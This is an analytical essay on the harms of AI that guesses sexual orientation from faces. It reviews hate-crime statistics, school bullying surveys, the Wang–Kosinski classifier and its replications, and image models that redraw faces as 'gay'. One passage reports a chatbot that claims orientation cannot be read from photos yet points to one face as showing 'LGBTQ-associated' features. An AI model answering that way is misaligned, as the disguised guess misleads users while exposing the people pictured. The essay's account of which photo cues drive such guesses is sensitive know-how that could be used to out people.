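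The attempt may also cause her trouble among other lesbians. In the experiment by Datta and colleagues, hair did more to separate the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones for women than for men. They relate this to a long history of short hair as a marker of lesbian identity. Lesbians have faced pressure to keep their hair short so that others accept them as really lesbian. A woman who grows her hair out because of a camera becomes harder for other women to recognise as a lesbian, and such recognition was the original purpose of gaydar.

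Wachter and Mittelstadt expect this kind of adjustment wherever people don't know what a system will conclude about them. They cite work on American writers who censored themselves because of government surveillance, and on surveillance's effect on Wikipedia use. That work makes the general effect believable, but it doesn't measure how many gay people have changed their appearance because of a model. Motive also matters, because someone who changes her hair for fear of losing her job is reacting to what people might do with a flag, and the perception account already explains her fear. The sorting account better explains why a man in a tolerant city, with nothing to fear, might still resent having to wonder what his face reveals.

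### If the models get better

The three accounts disagree most clearly about what happens as accuracy improves. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 400 are gay, and 200 of those have told nobody. Three models each flag 400 people and are as likely to flag a closeted gay person as an open one.

| Model | Straight people flagged | Gay people flagged | Hidden gay people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
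| Guesses at random | 384 | 16 | 8 |
| Right about one flag in four | 300 | 100 | 50 |
| Never wrong | 0 | 400 | 200 |

If hostile people act on every flag, then under the perception account each model endangers all 400 people it flags, however many of them are gay. The number in danger would differ between models only if persecutors trusted one model more than another.

On the exposure account, the three models are very different, because the random one reveals eight secrets and the perfect one reveals 200. On this account, straight people should welcome each improvement in accuracy, while gay people who are hiding their orientation should dread it.

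This prediction depends on accuracy among people who hide their orientation, which published figures may not capture. As Gelman and colleagues point out, Wang and Kosinski studied users of a dating site who called themselves gay and wanted others to know. A model could get much better at recognising such people, and so raise its published accuracy, without getting any better at recognising a married man who has never told anyone. The danger of exposure would then be unchanged.

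On the sorting account, greater accuracy does not make the practice more acceptable, because all 10,000 people have their faces read either way. It may make matters worse, because employers and officials who would be embarrassed to use a system that is usually wrong might adopt one that is usually right, and critics could no longer call it junk.

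## How far attackers act on perception alone

If being taken for gay is enough to get someone hurt, some victims of anti-gay violence should be straight. Two killings in New York City show that this happens, and surveys of crime victims and schoolchildren give a rough idea of how often. The same surveys also contain evidence against the idea that attackers act on perception alone. Many gay victims know their attackers well, and a relative or former friend may already know that the victim is gay.

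### Two killings in New York City

Early on December 7, 2008, two brothers from Ecuador, José and Romel Sucuzhañay, were walking home through Bushwick, in Brooklyn. Romel was very drunk and José was holding him up. They crossed in front of a car stopped at a red light, and the driver, Keith Phoenix, shouted an anti-gay slur at them. José kicked the car, or lifted his foot as if to kick it. Hakim Scott, a passenger, jumped out and smashed a beer bottle over José's head, then chased Romel down the street with the broken bottle while Phoenix beat José with a baseball bat. José died of his injuries. This account comes from *People v Scott* (2013), a ruling by New York's Appellate Division, Second Department.

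Other accounts differ over what the men in the car saw. CBS News' *Hate Crime Murder* reports that José was the drunk one and that Romel had put a coat around him against the cold. Gay City News' *Hate Crime Murder Conviction in Sucuzhanay Case* says the two were huddling for warmth, and WNYC's *Quinn Says Manslaughter Verdict in Sucuzhanay Killing Sets a Bad Precedent* (2010) says they were arm in arm. In every version the two men are touching in the street, and none mentions any other reason for taking them for a gay couple.

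Prosecutors charged both men with murder as a hate crime, so the juries had to consider motive. Scott's jury acquitted him of murder and of manslaughter as a hate crime, and convicted him of ordinary manslaughter and attempted assault. The appeal court later cut his sentence from 37 years to 29. Phoenix's first trial ended without a verdict. According to Gay City News, eleven jurors wanted to convict him of murder and one held out for manslaughter, but the jury did not believe the attack was a hate crime. In June 2010 a second jury convicted him of murder as a hate crime. Newsday reported a sentence of 37 years to life. The Appellate Division, Second Department, upheld the conviction in *People v Phoenix* (2016).

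Only one of the three juries found a hate crime. Phoenix's lawyer called the killing a drunken quarrel that got out of hand, and said Phoenix had thought José was carrying a gun. Romel remembered an anti-Latino slur, while two other witnesses heard an anti-gay one. José was Latino, so any anti-Latino hostility would not have depended on a mistake about him. The attackers' belief that the brothers were a couple explains the anti-gay slur, but José's kick came after the slur and before the attack with the bottle. The juries disagreed about how much that belief contributed to the beating.

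Anthony Collao was 18 when six teenagers beat him to death in Woodhaven, Queens, in March 2011. He had just left a birthday party hosted by two openly gay men. The six had crashed the party, where they reportedly smashed windows and flashed gang signs (The Advocate, *Antigay Party Crashers Charged With Hate-Crime Murder*, 2011). They chased Collao while shouting anti-gay slurs and beat him with weapons that included a metal pipe and a piece of fencing. The district attorney said the attackers wrongly believed Collao was gay (Newman, *Last two gang members sentenced in fatal Woodhaven beating*, 2016).

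The attackers probably assumed Collao was gay because he was at the party. Martinez (2016), in *Final two defendents plead guilty in Woodhaven beating death*, writes that he left with his girlfriend, though Newman describes his companion as another man. If Martinez is right, the attackers missed or ignored a fairly good sign that they were wrong.

The prosecutors' charges included second-degree murder as a hate crime, but all six defendants pleaded guilty to lesser offences, so no jury ruled on their motive. They received between four and 18 years. They also took Collao's baseball cap and sneakers, so they may have had more than one motive.

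In both killings the attackers seem to have judged a man by the company he was in, and neither group checked whether they were right. The perception account predicts this. But newspapers take a particular interest in a killing when the victim turns out to be straight, so a collection of such reports would be weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

### Electric shocks for a man who likes shopping

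An attacker's motive is hard to be sure of after the event, but an experiment can change what people believe about a victim while keeping everything else the same. The psychologists William Cox and Patricia Devine (2014) ran such an experiment using electric shocks in *Stereotyping to Infer Group Membership Creates Plausible Deniability for Prejudice-Based Aggression*.

Researchers told 166 undergraduates that the study was about forming impressions. Each student would play a game against a man they could not see, and the winner of each round would give the loser a shock. Beforehand, some students read the statement "I am gay" from their opponent, while others read "I like shopping", which only hints at a stereotype of gay men. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *“But I Didn’t Know!” People Show Prejudice-Based Aggression When It’s Easily Deniable*, there was no opponent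 and the experimenters had fixed who won each round. They measured aggression by the length and strength of the shocks.

Cox and Devine also measured two reasons a student might have for avoiding prejudice. Internal motivation is a personal conviction that prejudice is wrong, while external motivation is a concern about what other people will think. The results depended on both:

| Students' motivation | Shocks after "I am gay" | Shocks after "I like shopping" |
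|---|---|---|
| High internal | Low | Low |
| Low internal, low external | High | High |
| Low internal, high external | Low | High |

The students in the last row held back when the man said he was gay, because anyone watching could have attributed a harsh shock to prejudice. When they knew only that he liked shopping, they could claim they had no idea he might be gay. Cox and Devine call this plausible deniability.

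These students gave a man a stronger shock when they had only a hint that he was gay than when he said so plainly. A straight man who happens to like shopping would therefore get the strong shock, while an openly gay man would not.

A model's guess might give someone the same kind of excuse. If a student privately asks a chatbot whether a classmate is gay, nobody else knows about the suspicion its answer creates. But the student can no longer plausibly claim ignorance if an app shows the guess to everyone or records who looked it up.

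The experiment is limited as evidence about violence. All 166 participants were students, and the change in behaviour appeared in only one group of them. The rules of the game required the winner to give shocks, whereas a street attacker breaks the law and risks being hurt. Neither condition used a man who gave no hint of his sexual orientation, so the results do not show how much of the aggression came from thinking that he was gay. Some students may just have looked down on a man who likes shopping.

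### Gender nonconformity as a clue, and as the thing attacked

A man's liking for shopping hints that he is gay only if people connect the two. Cox and Devine (2015), in *Stereotypes Possess Heterogeneous Directionality*, tested how readily people make such connections. They gave each of 2,049 undergraduates one short description of a man and asked for the first five things that came to mind. About 35 students saw each description. The table shows, for some of the descriptions, the share of students who wrote "gay" or a synonym.

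| "A man who…" | Students who thought of "gay" |
|---|---|
| wears tight clothing | 81.1% |
| is a hairdresser | 75.0% |
| has a lot of female friends | 65.6% |
| likes going shopping | 62.5% |
| is feminine | 57.9% |
| has a lisp | 17.1% |
| doesn't like sports | 17.1% |

Most of these are forms of gender nonconformity, and a single one was often enough for students to infer that a man was gay. The association was much weaker in the other direction. Of the students who read "a man who is gay", only 3% mentioned shopping and none mentioned hairdressing. Cox and Devine conclude that people use many of these stereotypes more to guess who is gay than to describe gay men. They trace many of them to the 1930s, when American films could not show gay characters and hinted at them through effeminate manners, flamboyant clothes and lisps.

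A student can think "gay" on reading about a hairdresser and at once dismiss the idea as a cliché, so a word that comes to mind isn't necessarily a belief. The instructions also told students not to censor themselves, whereas people usually do when they judge someone in public. Still, an attacker may act on the thought alone.

The evidence on gender nonconformity may also mean that some attackers simply object to a man's softness and don't use it as a clue to anything. *Safe Place to Learn*, from the California Safe Schools Coalition, describes a 2003 survey in which 27% of students said they had been harassed for gender nonconformity. Just over half thought their school unsafe for boys who were less masculine than other boys, and 34% thought it unsafe for girls who were less feminine than other girls. A network of student clubs for gay and straight pupils helped run the survey, so its sample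 may not be typical. The FBI also counts this kind of hostility separately. Its 2024 data include 145 offences against gender-nonconforming people, according to Gay City News' *Anti-LGBTQ hate crimes persisted in 2024*.

The attacker's motive affects how much AI that infers sexual orientation could influence an attack. If a bully hits a soft-spoken boy because he thinks the boy is gay, information about the boy's orientation could change what the bully does. If the bully hits him for being soft-spoken, a model that scored the boy as straight would not protect him, and one that flagged him as gay would add little to the danger. The shock experiment cannot separate the two motives, because liking shopping both suggests that a man is gay and departs from what people expect of men.

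### How many victims are straight

Police figures can't show how many victims were straight. The FBI data list more than 2,278 people whom offenders targeted over sexual orientation in 2024. *Hate crimes against LGBT people* (Flores, Stotzer and colleagues, 2022) explains that such data have recorded the offender's motive but not the victim's identity, so a straight man mistaken for gay counts the same as a gay man.

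Flores and colleagues used the National Crime Victimization Survey, for which US Census Bureau staff interview a large sample of households every six months. Since 2016, interviewers have asked people aged 16 or over about their sexual orientation and gender identity. The survey also covers crimes that nobody reported to the police. A violent crime counts as a hate crime when the victim suspects bias and has some evidence for it, such as hateful language, hate symbols or confirmation from the police. Violent crimes include threats and attempted attacks, and about two thirds of the hate crimes were simple assaults.

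Using data from 2017 to 2019, they found 6.6 violent hate crimes per 1,000 LGBT people and 0.8 per 1,000 non-LGBT people. (The paper's abstract gives 0.6 for the second rate, but the odds ratio printed beside it fits 0.8.) Victims, who could name more than one kind of bias, cited sexual orientation in 75.2% of the hate crimes against LGBT people and 1.9% of those against non-LGBT people. Non-LGBT victims mostly cited race.

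Flores and colleagues did not calculate what share of the victims of anti-gay violence were straight, but their figures allow a rough estimate, made by multiplying each group's victimization rate by its share of the population and by the share of its victims who cited sexual orientation.

| | LGBT | Non-LGBT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 16 or over | 2.1% | 94.9% |
| Violent hate crimes per 1,000 people in the group | 6.6 | 0.8 |
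| Violent hate crimes per million people in the whole population | 139 | 759 |
| Share that victims put down to sexual orientation | 75.2% | 1.9% |
| Those crimes per million people in the whole population | 104 | 14 |

Of the 118 crimes in the last row, 14 (about 12%) had a victim who was not LGBT. This is a share of incidents, not people, because one person can be a victim more than once. The figure leaves out the 3.1% of people whom the researchers could not classify.

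The share of victims who are not LGBT is much larger if the calculation includes bias over gender. For violent hate crimes that victims attributed to sexual orientation, gender or both, Flores and colleagues give rates of 5.4 per 1,000 LGBT people and 0.2 per 1,000 non-LGBT people. Multiplying these rates by each group's share of the population gives 113 crimes against LGBT people and 190 against non-LGBT people per million people overall, so non-LGBT people make up about 63% of the victims.

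Nearly all of that increase comes from people who said the offender targeted them over their gender. The survey did not define "gender", so a straight woman whose attacker shouted abuse about women would reasonably answer yes, even if nobody took her for a lesbian. The 12% figure is therefore the better guide to mistaken identity. It probably leaves out some straight men whose attackers took them for gay, because a man attacked for seeming effeminate could have cited gender instead of sexual orientation.

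Both estimates are very uncertain because they depend on a small number of victims. The 1.9% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.7%. That range alone would put the non-LGBT share between about 1% and 21%. The rate of 6.6 for LGBT people has a standard error of 2.3. If the true rate were 2.1, near the bottom of its plausible range, the non-LGBT share would rise from 12% to 30%. For the larger estimate, the uncertainty in the LGBT rate alone would allow anything from about 48% to 89%.

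The survey also counts gay people who told the interviewer they were straight as non-LGBT, and there are so many straight people that even a small share of such answers matters. LGBT people suffered about five violent hate crimes per 1,000 people over sexual orientation. If three in every thousand people were gay or bisexual, told the interviewer they were straight and faced that same risk, they would account for all 14 of the crimes against people recorded as non-LGBT. A closeted man probably faces a lower risk than an open one because fewer people suspect him, so this is unlikely to explain the whole 12%, but it could explain a good part of it.

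An anti-gay slur also doesn't always mean the attacker thought the victim was gay. A man who hears one during a fight over a parking space may report a hate crime over sexual orientation, although the other driver never wondered whether he was gay. The survey includes a question about whether the offender acted on a perception of the victim's characteristics, "even if inaccurate", and 9.4% of non-LGBT hate crime victims said yes. But that question also covers race, religion and other characteristics, so the figure can't be used to count straight people whose attackers took them for gay.

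Even if the 12% is about right, LGBT people face a much higher risk. The estimate implies about 5,000 violent hate crimes over sexual orientation per million LGBT people, and about 15 per million non-LGBT people. Straight victims make up a noticeable share only because there are so many straight people.

More recent data don't settle the matter. The Williams Institute's *Anti-LGBT Victimization in the United States* (2025) found similar overall rates in 2022 and 2023, at 6.4 violent hate crimes per 1,000 LGBT people and 0.7 per 1,000 others, but didn't break them down by type of bias. Later studies may have less data. The institute's *New study documents pervasive hate crimes against transgender people* mentions efforts to remove gender identity from federal surveys, including the one behind these figures.

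### Bullying at school

Surveys of schoolchildren suggest a much larger share of straight victims. Rodríguez-Hidalgo and Hurtado-Mellado (2019), in *Prevalence and Psychosocial Predictors of Homophobic Victimization among Adolescents*, questioned 820 students aged 11 to 19 at five schools in the Spanish province of Córdoba. Of the 674 who called themselves heterosexual, 23.9% reported homophobic victimisation, compared with 19.6% of the 97 who were unsure of their orientation and 14.3% of the 49 who called themselves gay or bisexual. Heterosexual students therefore made up roughly 161 of the 187 victims, or about 86%.

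The students who called themselves gay or bisexual did report more frequent abuse. On a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (more than once a week), they averaged 1.67 for insults, compared with 1.17 for heterosexual students. But the finding that heterosexual students were at least as likely to be victims at all is hard to reconcile with the crime survey, in which LGBT people were at far greater risk.

The questionnaire's wording may partly explain this. It asked about discriminatory experiences "between heterosexuals, homosexuals or bisexuals", then listed general kinds of bullying such as hitting and pushing, so some students may have reported bullying unrelated to sexual orientation. The schools were also a convenience sample, and the share of victims among gay and bisexual students is based on only 49 people, seven of whom were victims.

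A 2010 survey of more than 24,000 students in Washington State used a clearer question, which asked about bullying over perceived sexual orientation. The University of Washington reported that 14% of boys in eighth grade, who are about 13, had experienced it, compared with 11% in tenth grade and 9% in twelfth. Among girls the figures were 11%, 10% and 6%. Donald Patrick, who led the study, said the effects were profound for young people whom others perceive "rightly or wrongly" to be gay, lesbian or bisexual.

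The published summary doesn't separate boys rightly perceived as gay from those wrongly perceived, but a rough lower bound for the second group is possible. In the Spanish sample, 6% of students called themselves gay or bisexual. If the share in Washington was similar and bullies picked on every one of those boys, they would account for 6 of the 14 percentage points in eighth grade. The other 8 points, more than half, would be boys who did not call themselves gay or bisexual. The real share would be higher, because bullies surely missed some of the gay boys. But some boys who call themselves straight at 13 will later come out, so the bullies may have guessed right more often than the boys' own answers suggest.

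An older report from the same state looked at what had made the offenders pick their targets. The Safe Schools Coalition, an alliance of public and private organisations, interviewed 117 people between 1994 and 1998 about 111 incidents of anti-gay harassment and violence in Washington schools. It recorded why offenders seemed to have chosen each of the 148 people they targeted:

| Apparent reason | People targeted |
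|---|---|
| Defended gay people's rights or had gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender friends | 38 |
| Openly gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender | 34 |
| Fitted a stereotype | 31 |
| No apparent or known reason | 23 |
| Had come out to someone in private, who broke the confidence | 15 |
| "Found out", for example from a stolen diary | 5 |
| Had HIV | 2 |

The stereotypes included short hair on girls and, for one boy, being soft-spoken and studying in his free time. At least seven of the 148 identified as heterosexual, but the interviewers did not learn everyone's orientation, so the true number is probably higher. The Coalition warns against drawing percentages from a study like this one, since it relied on people who chose to report an incident.

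The largest group is made up of victims like Anthony Collao, who had been at a gay couple's party. Offenders targeted them for their friends and opinions, and it isn't clear that the offenders always thought they were gay. Bullies may target a student who defends a gay classmate because they regard her as a traitor.

For the 23 people with no apparent reason, some callers were unsure whether the offenders had thought their targets were gay, because the slur may only have been a handy insult. One target was a six-year-old who had to ask his father what the word meant, and nobody needed a belief about the boy's sexual orientation to insult him. School surveys about anti-gay bullying probably include many such insults and so overstate how often children act on a mistaken belief that someone is gay.

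### Attackers who already know

The crime survey suggests that strangers guessing in the street, the pattern that the two New York killings fit, account for only some anti-LGBT violence. Flores and colleagues found that LGBT victims knew the offender well in 49.1% of violent hate crimes, while the offender was a stranger in 36.7%. About 55% of the crimes took place at or near the victim's home.

Flores and colleagues note that people who know a gay man well are more likely to know that he is gay, and that relatives and acquaintances may police how someone behaves. A father who beats his son after finding a love letter is acting on what he has learned, not on cues seen from a distance. If cases like this are common, the usual attacker knows the victim is gay, and people wrongly taken to be gay are attacked in a smaller number of cases involving strangers.

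Earlier research found that strangers committed most anti-gay hate crimes, often in public places. Flores and colleagues suggest that this research relied on less representative samples. They add that police reports may miss violence within families, and that adults often call an attack between teenagers bullying even when it meets the definition of a hate crime.

The 49.1% has a standard error of 14.9 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 78%. Offenders who knew the victim well may still not have known the victim's sexual orientation. The survey did not ask whether the offender knew or guessed, and Flores and colleagues call for research on that question. Non-LGBT victims knew the offender well in only 10.7% of cases, but most of those victims cited race, so the contrast is weak evidence about straight people whose attackers took them for gay.

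The perception account also covers attackers who know their victim is gay, since knowledge is a kind of belief. The father would probably have beaten his son even if the letter had been a forgery, which supports the claim that belief sets off the violence. But this doesn't show that attackers are mostly guessing. If many of them have good evidence, their victims are mostly gay, which fits the estimate of roughly 88% better than it fits the school surveys.

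An attacker who already knows someone's orientation learns nothing new from a model's output. The output matters more for people like the 20 in the Safe Schools Coalition's table who had confided in someone or whose secret came out through something like a stolen diary. They had hidden their orientation from their attackers until somebody revealed it. A classmate with a chatbot and a few photographs could try to learn the same thing without stealing anything, though a guess from a photograph is much weaker evidence than a diary, and the classmate would have to believe it.

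## What models can tell from faces

A classmate who runs a photograph through a model gets only a score, whereas a stolen diary reveals what its owner wrote. Researchers disagree about how accurate such scores are and what in the photograph produces them. Most of the debate concerns Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's 2018 study of faces and later attempts to replicate it.

### The 2018 study

Yilun Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website and labeled the users gay or straight based on what they said about themselves. They kept only white users, since their attempts to get a more diverse sample had failed. They balanced the sample so that about half the men and half the women were gay.

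Wang and Kosinski used an existing neural network, VGG-Face, which other researchers had trained on photographs of 2,622 celebrities to recognise the same person in different pictures. VGG-Face turns a face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these to 500 and fitted a logistic regression to predict each person's labelled sexual orientation from them. To avoid testing the model on faces it had already seen, they split the sample into 20 parts, trained on 19 and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

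From one photograph of each person, the model reached an AUC (the share of gay–straight pairs it ranks correctly) of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs of each person, the AUC rose to 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. (Versions of the abstract with a different figure for women also circulate, but the published one has 0.71.)

The human judges, at 0.61 and 0.54, did much worse. People also seem to judge faces as gay too often. John Leuner's *A Replication Study* describes a 2010 experiment in which people assumed that about 90% of the population was straight but labelled only 60% of faces as straight. Guessing this way will mislabel many straight people as gay.

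### Two replications

Leuner wrote the replication as a master's student at the University of Pretoria in South Africa. He gathered 20,910 photographs from three dating sites, with users from many countries, and rebuilt the original model. Dawei Wang's doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), followed the same procedure with 31,762 new photographs of white users of one American dating site. The journal that published the original study also published Wang's, as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022).

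The table gives the AUCs. Dawei Wang's main figures use each person's average score across however many photographs that person had, so they are not strictly single-photograph results.

| Study | Photographs | Men | Women | Men, several photographs each | Women, several photographs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yilun Wang and Kosinski | 35,326 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.91 (five) | 0.83 (five) |
| Leuner | 20,910 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 (three) | 0.88 (three) |
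| Dawei Wang | 31,762 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 (five) | 0.73 (five) |

Kosinski and Wang list both as successful replications, which is fair in that both models did clearly better than guessing. But neither came close to 0.81 for men from a single photograph, and both classified women more accurately than men, at least with one photograph per person. Leuner thinks the transgender women among his straight female users may have made the women in his data easier to classify.

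Leuner's model may also have been picking up which website a photograph came from, as well as the person's sexual orientation. The general dating site he used had too few gay users, so he added a site for gay men and a site for lesbians. Before he filtered the pictures, about 90% of the gay men's photographs and 93% of the lesbians' came from those two sites, while every straight user's photograph came from the general one. Dating sites may compress or process pictures differently, and Leuner acknowledges that a model could detect the traces. Dawei Wang's photographs all came from one site, so that study avoids this problem.

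### Doubts about the original data

In December 2024 the statistician Andrew Gelman, who with Mattson and Simpson had already criticised the 2018 study, challenged it again in a blog post titled *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*. An anonymous psychologist had sent him a reanalysis of the data that Wang and Kosinski share online.

Part of the reanalysis concerns the sample size. Wang and Kosinski wrote that they had removed some users at random to balance the groups. If so, shuffling the full list of users and repeating the removal should give numbers close to the published ones. In five million shuffles, between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians remained. The published table has 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians, both below those ranges.

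The more serious finding is that every AUC was below 0.57 when the reanalysts shuffled a later version of the data once, applied the same trimming procedure and ran the classifier again.

They concluded that somebody must have sorted the original list by hand. Gelman was less sure that this was the only explanation, but he agreed that the researchers had probably not assembled the dataset quite as they described. He had not looked at the raw data or run the code himself.

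The discrepancy could have a more mundane explanation. To protect the users, Wang and Kosinski removed some variables, reordered the face numbers and added a little random noise before sharing the files. They warned that results might be "minimally different", but Gelman observed that the differences looked larger than that. If the code matches faces to labels by their position in a list, reordering one list without the other would push the AUC towards 0.5 however good the data were. Someone would have to rerun the code to find out whether this happened.

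Kosinski and Wang last updated their note to their critics in March 2022, before Gelman's post, and neither replied in the comments below the post.

Even if the reanalysis is right, it can't show that dating photographs contain no information about sexual orientation. Leuner and Dawei Wang collected their own pictures and got well above 0.57, but their results don't support the headline figure for men. An estimate between 0.65 and 0.70 is better supported for a man's dating photographs, and that is far from enough to tell who is gay.

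### Beards, glasses and camera angles

Yilun Wang and Kosinski thought the shape of the face accounted for much of their result. They averaged the faces that the model scored as most likely to be gay or straight. The average gay male face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight male face, while the average lesbian face had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average straight female face. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that a male fetus exposed to too little male hormone, or a female fetus exposed to too much, is more likely to grow up gay and to have a face less typical of its sex.

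The study's best evidence was a model that used only the outline of the face, which is harder for a man to change than his beard. It reached an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, proposed a simpler explanation. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell were machine learning researchers at Google, and Todorov was a psychologist at Princeton who studies how people judge faces. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation, and found ordinary explanations for several of the differences:

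- Straight men under 31 were 75% more likely than gay men of that age to have a beard, goatee or moustache. But gay men in their forties had as much facial hair as straight men, which is hard to explain by hormones before birth.
- Gay men and women wore glasses more often, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Straight women under 40 wore contact lenses more, although they reported eyesight problems at about the same rate.
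- Straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors, so sunlight, not testosterone, may explain why their faces looked darker.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used only the survey answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. If only one wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and if both or neither did, they tossed a coin. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like lipstick, hair length and working outdoors, raised the accuracy to 70%, almost the same as the 71% Wang and Kosinski had got from faces. A guess based on height alone was right 51% of the time.

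Critics also argued that camera angle could explain the differences in jaw shape. Photographing a face from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, and Wang and Kosinski's average straight man had those features. Straight men may hold the phone lower when they take selfies, and straight women higher. VGG-Face is supposed to ignore the angle of the head, but the researcher Tom White could still use its output to identify, without a mistake, which of 576 test pictures showed a head facing right.

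The survey shows that a few choices about appearance are enough to guess women's sexual orientation as accurately as the model did. It doesn't show that the model used those choices, and the researchers didn't work out a comparable guess for men, for whom Wang and Kosinski had reported much higher accuracy.

### Testing the explanations

Leuner tested several of these ideas. He balanced his male photographs so that half the gay men and half the straight men had facial hair, and the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Balancing for glasses gave the same result. Head angle correlated only weakly with sexual orientation, and the strongest correlation was 0.16. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had photographed themselves twice, once to fit a straight stereotype and once to fit a gay one, and Leuner's models gave each of them the same label both times. That test proves very little because it covered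 only three people and six photographs.

Beards, glasses or camera angle alone therefore can't explain what the models detected, though several small differences together still might. Leuner's results also count against the theory that the models detected anatomical differences. The outline of the face was among the most informative features in the 2018 study but among the least informative in Leuner's data, where the eyes were the most informative. If hormones before birth shaped gay people's jaws, the outline should have been more informative, although Leuner's users came from many countries and those in the 2018 study were all white Americans.

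The best evidence that models use presentation comes from pictures too coarse to show a nose or a jaw. Leuner shrank each photograph to a grid of five by five coloured squares, and the model still reached an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, compared with 0.68 and 0.77 for the full pictures. When he reduced each picture to a single colour, the model did barely better than chance.

In one experiment, Dawei Wang covered the middle of each photograph with a grey mask, in 29 steps of increasing size, and trained a new classifier at each step. Even when the mask hid 96.7% of the picture and left only a thin border, the classifier did better than chance. That border shows background, such as a wall, a garden or a bar, so the classifier could not have been using the shape of the jaw.

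Another experiment compared the brightness of faces with the brightness of their backgrounds. Gay men's photographs were brighter than straight men's, and lesbians' were darker than straight women's. In both cases the background differed in the same direction as the face and by a similar amount. Testosterone might darken straight men's skin, but it would not explain their darker backgrounds. Wang suggests several possible causes, including filters, lighting and a preference for taking pictures indoors or outdoors.

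Because the classifier was retrained on the masked pictures, these experiments show that the background contains information, but not that the original model relied on it. Kosinski and Wang say that they cropped the pictures closely and checked that their model responded to the face and ignored the background. Wang also calls some of the effects huge, which is too strong. Photographs blurred to 16 by 16 pixels gave modest AUCs of 0.62 for women and 0.59 for men.

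### Photographs that people don't choose

A better test would use photographs that researchers take themselves, with the same lighting and angle and no glasses or make-up. Dawei Wang recommends such photographs and says that dating photographs are unsuitable for answering questions about the shape of the face. None of the three studies of dating sites used photographs taken this way.

According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, several studies have found that people do no better than chance at judging sexual orientation from well-controlled photographs. In an early study of Facebook pictures, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from photographs the men had posted themselves. Accuracy fell to 52% with photographs that friends had posted, presumably because friends don't choose the picture that makes a man look most attractive to other men.

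Other researchers disagree about what human judges can do. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, a reply to Cox, Devine and two colleagues, counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 in which people guessed sexual orientation from faces better than chance, and rejects differences in photo quality as the explanation. Kosinski and Wang add that judges did no better on their dating photographs than on standardised ones in earlier laboratory studies, so the dating photographs were not unusually revealing, at least to people. Their model was also about as accurate on Facebook pictures. But users posted those pictures themselves too, and a man may choose his profile picture with the same care on both sites.

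Presentation probably accounts for much of what the models detect in dating photographs. The evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from anatomy, and Leuner concluded that his results didn't establish how much each contributes.

### Faces that AI models redraw

By 2026 researchers could ask commercial chatbots about faces without training a model. The vision-language models that Datta and colleagues tested mostly refused to say who was gay, but they did redraw invented faces to "look gay" or "look straight", and a separate classifier could sort the two sets of pictures with 83% to 88% accuracy. Those figures look better than the main AUCs in the two replications, which ran from 0.66 to 0.77, and could easily be mistaken for an improvement in detecting gay people, but they only measure how well the classifier sorted pictures of invented faces.

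In this experiment the label "gay" came from the researchers' prompt, whereas in the dating-site studies it came from the person in the photograph. The researchers asked for eight versions of each invented face, combining four races with "gay" and "straight", so the same face could appear under both labels. The original face therefore gave no clue to the label, and the classifier could only respond to what the image model had added.

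A program that sorts cartoons of Frenchmen from cartoons of Germans by looking for a beret could be very accurate, but it would not help border officers tell the nationality of real people.

The researchers ran several checks on what the models had added. In a small trial, the models sometimes gave the person a romantic partner or a rainbow pin, so the researchers prohibited extra people and symbols in the main experiment. Cropping the pictures to the face alone left accuracy at 85%, which suggests the difference was not in the background. Some of it was in expression, such as how wide the mouth was. When they used only pictures with fairly neutral mouths, accuracy fell to 72%, still well above chance. Skin and hair contributed most to the classifier's decisions.

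Pictures from Qwen, the open-weight model, were just as easy to sort, with accuracy of 84% to 90%. Each of the three models therefore depicts gay people in a consistent way. Datta and colleagues tested each model's pictures separately, so the results don't show that all three depict gay people in the same way. The models are likely to have learned many of the same clichés, though, because they were trained on large quantities of human pictures and text.

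A stereotype can sometimes help with guessing. If lesbians have short hair more often than straight women, a model that associates short hair with lesbians will do slightly better than chance on real women, for the same reason that the question about eyeshadow did. To find out how much better, someone would have to compare a chatbot's guesses with what real people say about themselves. Datta and colleagues used invented faces for ethical reasons. They also did not ask volunteers to judge the faces, since that would mean asking people to practise the guessing they criticise.

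A model can also offer a guess while appearing to refuse. When the researchers showed a model two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, in one case it replied that orientation cannot be determined from a photograph, but added that one of the pictures "exhibits some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". It then called such assumptions inappropriate.

The models also did not treat real people very differently when redrawing them. In a small check with 100 photographs of real faces, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 2.75% of the edits and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused 21.25%. Neither model is new anymore. In March 2026 the web version of Gemini still made such edits, while OpenAI's did not. Datta and colleagues expect developers to block the requests in later versions, and warn that blocking them can hide a stereotype without removing it.

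### If the signal is presentation

If models mostly respond to how people present themselves, the straight people they wrongly flag will be men who shave, wear glasses and like bright photographs, and women who don't wear eyeshadow. Most people keep such habits for years, so a model could flag the same man repeatedly from different pictures, and someone who checked the first flag against a second photograph would wrongly think it was confirmed.

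On the perception account, flagging a man as gay matters because it can get him hurt. Some flagged men are already in danger, since attackers also treat gender nonconformity as a clue. The flag adds little risk for a soft-spoken hairdresser whom strangers already take for gay. It adds more for a man flagged only because his photograph was well lit, since no passer-by would have suspected him.

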